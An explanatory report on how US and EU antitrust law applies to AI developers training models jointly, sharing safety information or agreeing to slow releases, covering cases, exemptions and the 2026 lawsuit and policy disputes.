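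Without guidelines, a consortium can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently expects to challenge the consortium's plan. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly answered some requests from medical suppliers that wanted to work together. A favourable letter makes government action less likely but doesn't rule it out, and private plaintiffs can still sue.

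### The European exemption

In the European Union, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition but exempts those whose benefits outweigh the harm. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. Regulation 2023/1066 automatically exempts many research agreements, provided they meet its conditions. According to its opening text, which Felstead quotes, joint research is most likely to bring progress if the partners contribute complementary skills, assets or activities. Three followers with nearly identical models and methods would fit that description less well than three with different strengths.

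If members already compete in products that the joint research could improve or replace, their combined market share must be no more than 25% when they sign. The three followers qualify with a combined share of 15%, but the three leaders don't. Members that don't compete in such products, such as a bank and a carmaker that want a model for their own use, face no market share limit at the start. If the members also exploit the results together, the exemption lasts for the research and for seven years after the first sale, which is far longer than any frontier model has stayed competitive.

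Market share depends heavily on what counts as the market. Three followers with a combined 15% of all AI sales might have 40% of the sales of AI for programming. If the European Commission treated programming as a separate market, they would lose the automatic exemption there. Share is also harder to measure for a free model, because its developer may have users but no revenue from it.

Every member must also have full access to the final results, for further research and for commercial use. A consortium can charge members for this access, provided the price isn't high enough to keep them out, but it can't rely on the exemption if it gives small contributors only a weaker or older model.

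An agreement loses the whole exemption if it contains certain restrictions, however small its members are. These include fixing the prices at which members sell separately, limiting output or sales in most circumstances, and stopping members from doing their own research in the same field after the joint project ends. During the project, members may promise to do such research only through the consortium. The American law is stricter and protects such a promise only if the venture needs it to prevent misuse of its secrets.

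| | Three followers | Three leaders |
|---|---|---|
| **Combined share of sales** | 15% | 75% |
| **Comparable research efforts outside the group** | 3 | Possibly none |
| **US test for the joint training** | Rule of reason | Rule of reason |
| **Within the safety zones of the old US guidelines** | Yes | No |
| **Automatic EU exemption** | Yes, if the terms comply | No |

The leaders' project could be legal in Europe without the automatic exemption. The leaders would have to show that it brought real improvements, that customers got a fair share of them, that every restriction was indispensable and that enough competition remained. The last condition would be the hardest to meet.

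### When a joint company counts as a merger

The Commission may review a company jointly owned by the members as a merger if they control it together and it operates permanently as an independent business, with its own management, money, staff and customers. A company that only did research for its owners wouldn't count. The three followers could therefore own a joint laboratory, sell their products separately and stay under the rules for research agreements. If the laboratory began selling the model mainly to outside customers, it would look much more like an independent business.

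The main size test for an EU review is whether the companies together have more than €5 billion in worldwide revenue and at least two of them have more than €250 million each in the EU. Smaller ventures may still need approval from national authorities. A venture that needs approval can't start operating without it. The first stage of an EU review takes 25 working days, and an in-depth investigation normally adds 90. The two stages together take more than five months, long enough for the leading developer to release a better model. In the United States, a joint company could also face a challenge under Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main American merger law.

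### Sharing secrets and reducing rival research

Companies that train a model together have to discuss data, methods and schedules. They may learn from these discussions when a competitor will release its next product, how much computing it can afford and what it plans to charge. Courts can treat exchanging such information as a violation even if nobody agrees on a price. Felstead notes that access to an unreleased model raises a similar problem, because the model's abilities may reveal its owner's commercial plans.

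A consortium can reduce the risk of collusion by giving sensitive information only to the people who need it and keeping it from those who could misuse it. If members split the cost of experiments, an outside accountant can check each member's spending and tell the others only what they owe. Engineers need to know how many chips will be available for a joint run, but not what a partner will charge for its next subscription. Authorities have reason to check that these safeguards work, because there is economic evidence that large networks of competitors may use joint research to collude.

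A joint project may also replace research that its members would otherwise have done separately. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors of using a joint research agreement to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The companies shared their patents on this equipment without charge, so none could gain an advantage by inventing something better. The government alleged that they had also agreed on when to install it. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

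The followers have a good answer to this concern if none of them could afford to build a competitive model alone, because their consortium would add a research effort near the frontier. If the leaders replaced their three programmes with one, they would remove two of the strongest research efforts. The leaders could keep their own research teams running alongside the joint project, as the members of SEMATECH did. That would help their legal case, but they would lose much of the saving from not duplicating work.

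### Common prices

Members that each sell the joint model must set their own prices. They can't agree on a minimum price, even to fund safety research. Felstead gives the example of two leading developers that promise not to sell their safest models below a set price. A court could condemn that promise without considering their motives.

Setting prices together is less of a legal risk if the members combine their businesses in that market. Texaco and Shell merged their refining and petrol sales in the western United States into a joint venture, which charged the same price for both brands. In 2006 the Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't illegal per se, because the two companies no longer competed with each other there and the venture was pricing its own products. Four years later, the court ruled that American football teams remained separate businesses when they licensed their logos through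 a joint company, so Section 1 still applied to their decisions. A consortium whose members all run their own chatbots would be more like the football teams.

European law gives smaller groups more freedom. If the three followers sold the joint model through one shared outlet, they could agree on its price to customers and keep the automatic exemption. But the outlet might count as a merger, in which case it would have to satisfy the merger rules instead.

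Fees between members can also raise prices. Suppose that for every million tokens a member serves, it spends $1 and pays $2 into a common fund, which the consortium later divides equally. A member that takes a customer from a partner bears $3 of costs on that sale, but the fund doesn't grow, because the partner would have paid the same fee. Competition can therefore push the price down to $3 but not to $1. A court may suspect that the fee is meant to prevent a price war if the fund simply returns the money to the members. They have a more defensible reason for the fee if the fund pays for the next training run, though a fixed annual fee could pay for training without raising the cost of each sale.

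### Project Glasswing and the excluded companies

A consortium may harm outsiders if it controls something they need to compete. Madhavi Singh makes this argument about Anthropic's Project Glasswing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Anthropic had decided that its Claude Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly, but through Glasswing it gave more than 40 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Apple and JPMorganChase, early access so they could find and fix security flaws. Anthropic built the model alone, so Glasswing wasn't a model consortium in the sense used here, but a consortium that kept its model from non-members would raise similar questions.

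Singh thinks Glasswing could break Section 1 in two ways. Its members share technical information and best practices, which might lead them to behave alike in the market. They may also be refusing, as a group, to deal with their rivals. Google could secure its browser before smaller competitors secured theirs, and the security company CrowdStrike got the model while other security companies didn't. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle were also absent, and Singh finds it unclear how Anthropic chose the members. Singh recommends that the companies seek a business review letter, which could limit what information they exchange, what they use the model for and how long they keep exclusive access.

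A single company can generally choose its customers, so Anthropic's decision about who could use Mythos isn't a boycott unless the members agreed among themselves to keep others out. Even then, under a 1985 Supreme Court ruling on a purchasing cooperative for office-supply shops, exclusion from a cooperative is illegal per se only if the group has market power or exclusive access to something rivals need to compete. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to limit access, since attackers could have used the same model to find flaws before anyone fixed them. By November 2026, other organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research could apply to Anthropic for access to a later version, Mythos 5.2.

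Members may have separate protection when they exchange security information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for security purposes. But Congress made the law temporary and let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025, so companies can't rely on it indefinitely. The exemption also wouldn't cover a member that used the model to improve its commercial products, which is one of Singh's main worries.

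The three followers could probably exclude the leaders from their model with little legal risk, because the leaders have better ones. If the three leaders built the best model and refused to let smaller developers use it, those developers would have a stronger complaint. Some exclusion is legitimate, because it gives members a reason to pay. Giving members a few months' early access, as SEMATECH did, would be easier to defend than permanently excluding non-members.

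### Agreeing to slow down

Building a model together increases what the members can sell. If the three leaders instead agreed that none of them would release a more capable model for six months, they would be restricting output, which courts usually condemn per se. Neither the NCRPA nor the automatic European exemption would protect them.

AI developers that agreed to a delay could argue that it prevented a disaster, but the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. A society of professional engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that companies can't justify a restraint under Section 1 of the Sherman Act by claiming that competition is harmful. In Europe, the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 over a cartel with Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting it. The carmakers had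 held technical meetings about cleaning diesel exhaust and had agreed not to clean it better than the law required. The case shows that an agreement to hold back a technology can be a cartel even without price fixing. However, the carmakers had agreed to make their products less clean, while AI developers would say they were making theirs safer.

The legal risk of a slowdown depends on how it comes about. Felstead examines four versions of a plan by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers pause work when tests show that a model has dangerous abilities.

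| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| **Each developer decides for itself** | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Developers sign a contract to pause together** | High, and possibly illegal per se |
| **Each developer promises the same auditor to pause when any model fails** | Still serious, but independent tests help the case for the rule of reason |
| **A law requires the pause** | None |

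For the version with an auditor, Felstead compares AI developers with sports leagues, whose teams have to agree on rules before they can offer a game. Because teams need such agreements, the Supreme Court judged their restrictions under the rule of reason in a 1984 case about televised college football. The comparison isn't very strong, because AI developers already sell models without agreeing on how fast to improve them.

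A company might also promise in advance to stop competing. In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead thinks OpenAI could lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But the other project would presumably have to agree to the assistance, and the two companies might then have an unlawful agreement to restrict output. The charter's conditions are so vague that the clause may never take effect.

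If tests showed that a consortium's joint model was dangerous, the consortium could delay its release as a decision about its own product. An agreement among members to hold back their separate models as well would be much harder to defend. Yet in Gan's model of the race, a closed consortium removes the incentive to hurry only if every competing developer joins and none does private research. The terms that would make a consortium most effective at slowing the race, full membership and a ban on private research, are therefore also the most likely to be illegal.

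### The dispute of autumn 2026

These questions became urgent on September 12, 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. Amodei asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but did not think companies had to wait for an exemption before starting work.

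Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make them in federal court in northern California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their central claim, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, is that the companies broke the law by publicly agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs argue that subscribers will get less for their money if AI improves more slowly than it would under competition. They don't object to companies asking the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption.

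To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that parallel behaviour isn't enough, even among competitors that are watching one another. The four executives who praised the same idea in public may have been expressing an opinion. But companies can also reach an agreement in public, and a court could read the statements as an invitation followed by three acceptances. The plaintiffs would also have to show harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both released new leading models in November, which makes it harder to argue that they had slowed down, although the models might have come sooner without the talks.

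On September 15, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson told an audience at Georgetown University that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He objected that regulation would keep new competitors out while the exemption would let the existing ones work together. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. He had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, so he is evidently not against all cooperation between competitors.

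The companies' request may also have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, which is much more than permission to talk about safety. "Moat-digging" means building barriers that protect a company from new competitors, so the administration's charge is close to Ferguson's.

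Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that earlier in the year some senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill. The exemption hadn't become law when Amodei asked for a waiver. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to such an exemption for companies this powerful.

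### The White House accord and the standards body

Two other plans from September involve the same companies, but neither would have them build a model together. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, NVIDIA and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes its main commitments, which are for each company to set up strong internal controls, have an independent auditor test them and form a board committee to read the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it.

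The accord carries little antitrust risk, because each company improves its own controls and remains free to compete. It gives them no permission to pool research or agree on a pace. Its text raises the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. According to reports summarized in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying auditors. The companies modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order on it didn't win enough support within the administration.

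The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA, which gives FINRA's rules some protection from antitrust suits. An AI body without a supervisor wouldn't have that protection. It could seek the benefits that the NCRPA gives to standards organizations, but it would need open procedures, a balance of interests and a way to appeal. Those benefits would cover the organization but not the companies that take part in it.

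Smaller companies already fear that the leaders will write the rules to suit themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In the early 1980s, companies in another industry used safety rules to exclude a competing product. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic pipes out of its electrical code. A maker of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the US Supreme Court ruled that the steel companies could be liable. An AI standards body could similarly exclude smaller developers if it required tests that only the largest could afford.

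### Safe harbours and their critics

Felstead agrees that many safety projects, such as testing one another's models or sharing incident reports, would probably survive a legal challenge. But companies may not be willing to risk one, because a lawsuit is expensive even if they win, and a cautious legal department can stop a useful project before it begins. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been a reason.

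Felstead therefore proposes safe harbours, rules that protect specified conduct in advance. Congress could amend the NCRPA to allow a pause in development that responds to a specific danger, lasts for a limited time and is open to review. It could also pass an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on the one for cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill of this kind, which would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent harm from frontier models. The institute also proposes letting the government ask a court to stop conduct that would otherwise be anticompetitive. The bill's wording fits joint testing better than an agreement to stop training.

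Guidance would be quicker than legislation. The FTC and the Justice Department could describe acceptable safety research in new guidelines and state that they will apply the rule of reason to it. However, a later administration could withdraw the guidelines, and they wouldn't bind private plaintiffs. The September lawsuit shows how soon such plaintiffs can sue.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies need special protection to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most thought guidance would be enough, and several said existing law already distinguishes useful cooperation from cartels. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another objected to letting agencies or courts weigh greater safety against lost competition, because they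 lack the expertise and companies would soon ask for the same treatment for other social goals. At least one was open to an exemption for explicit coordination.

The case for an exemption is weakest for joint training. The NCRPA already requires courts to apply the rule of reason and limits damages, and the three followers would have a reasonable defence even without special treatment. An exemption that let the three leaders merge their research would mainly free them from having to show that customers benefit. Guidance and prompt business review letters might well be enough for sharing information about dangers, and companies could test this by asking for a letter.

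An agreed slowdown is different, because guidance can't reliably protect companies from a private suit over an output restriction. Ferguson's suspicion is also most plausible here, since the companies that agreed to pause would have the largest lead to protect. Companies that believe a pause is necessary can still lobby together for a law that requires one, because the Supreme Court has long held that antitrust law doesn't forbid competitors from petitioning the government. Such a law would also apply to developers that refused to join a voluntary agreement.
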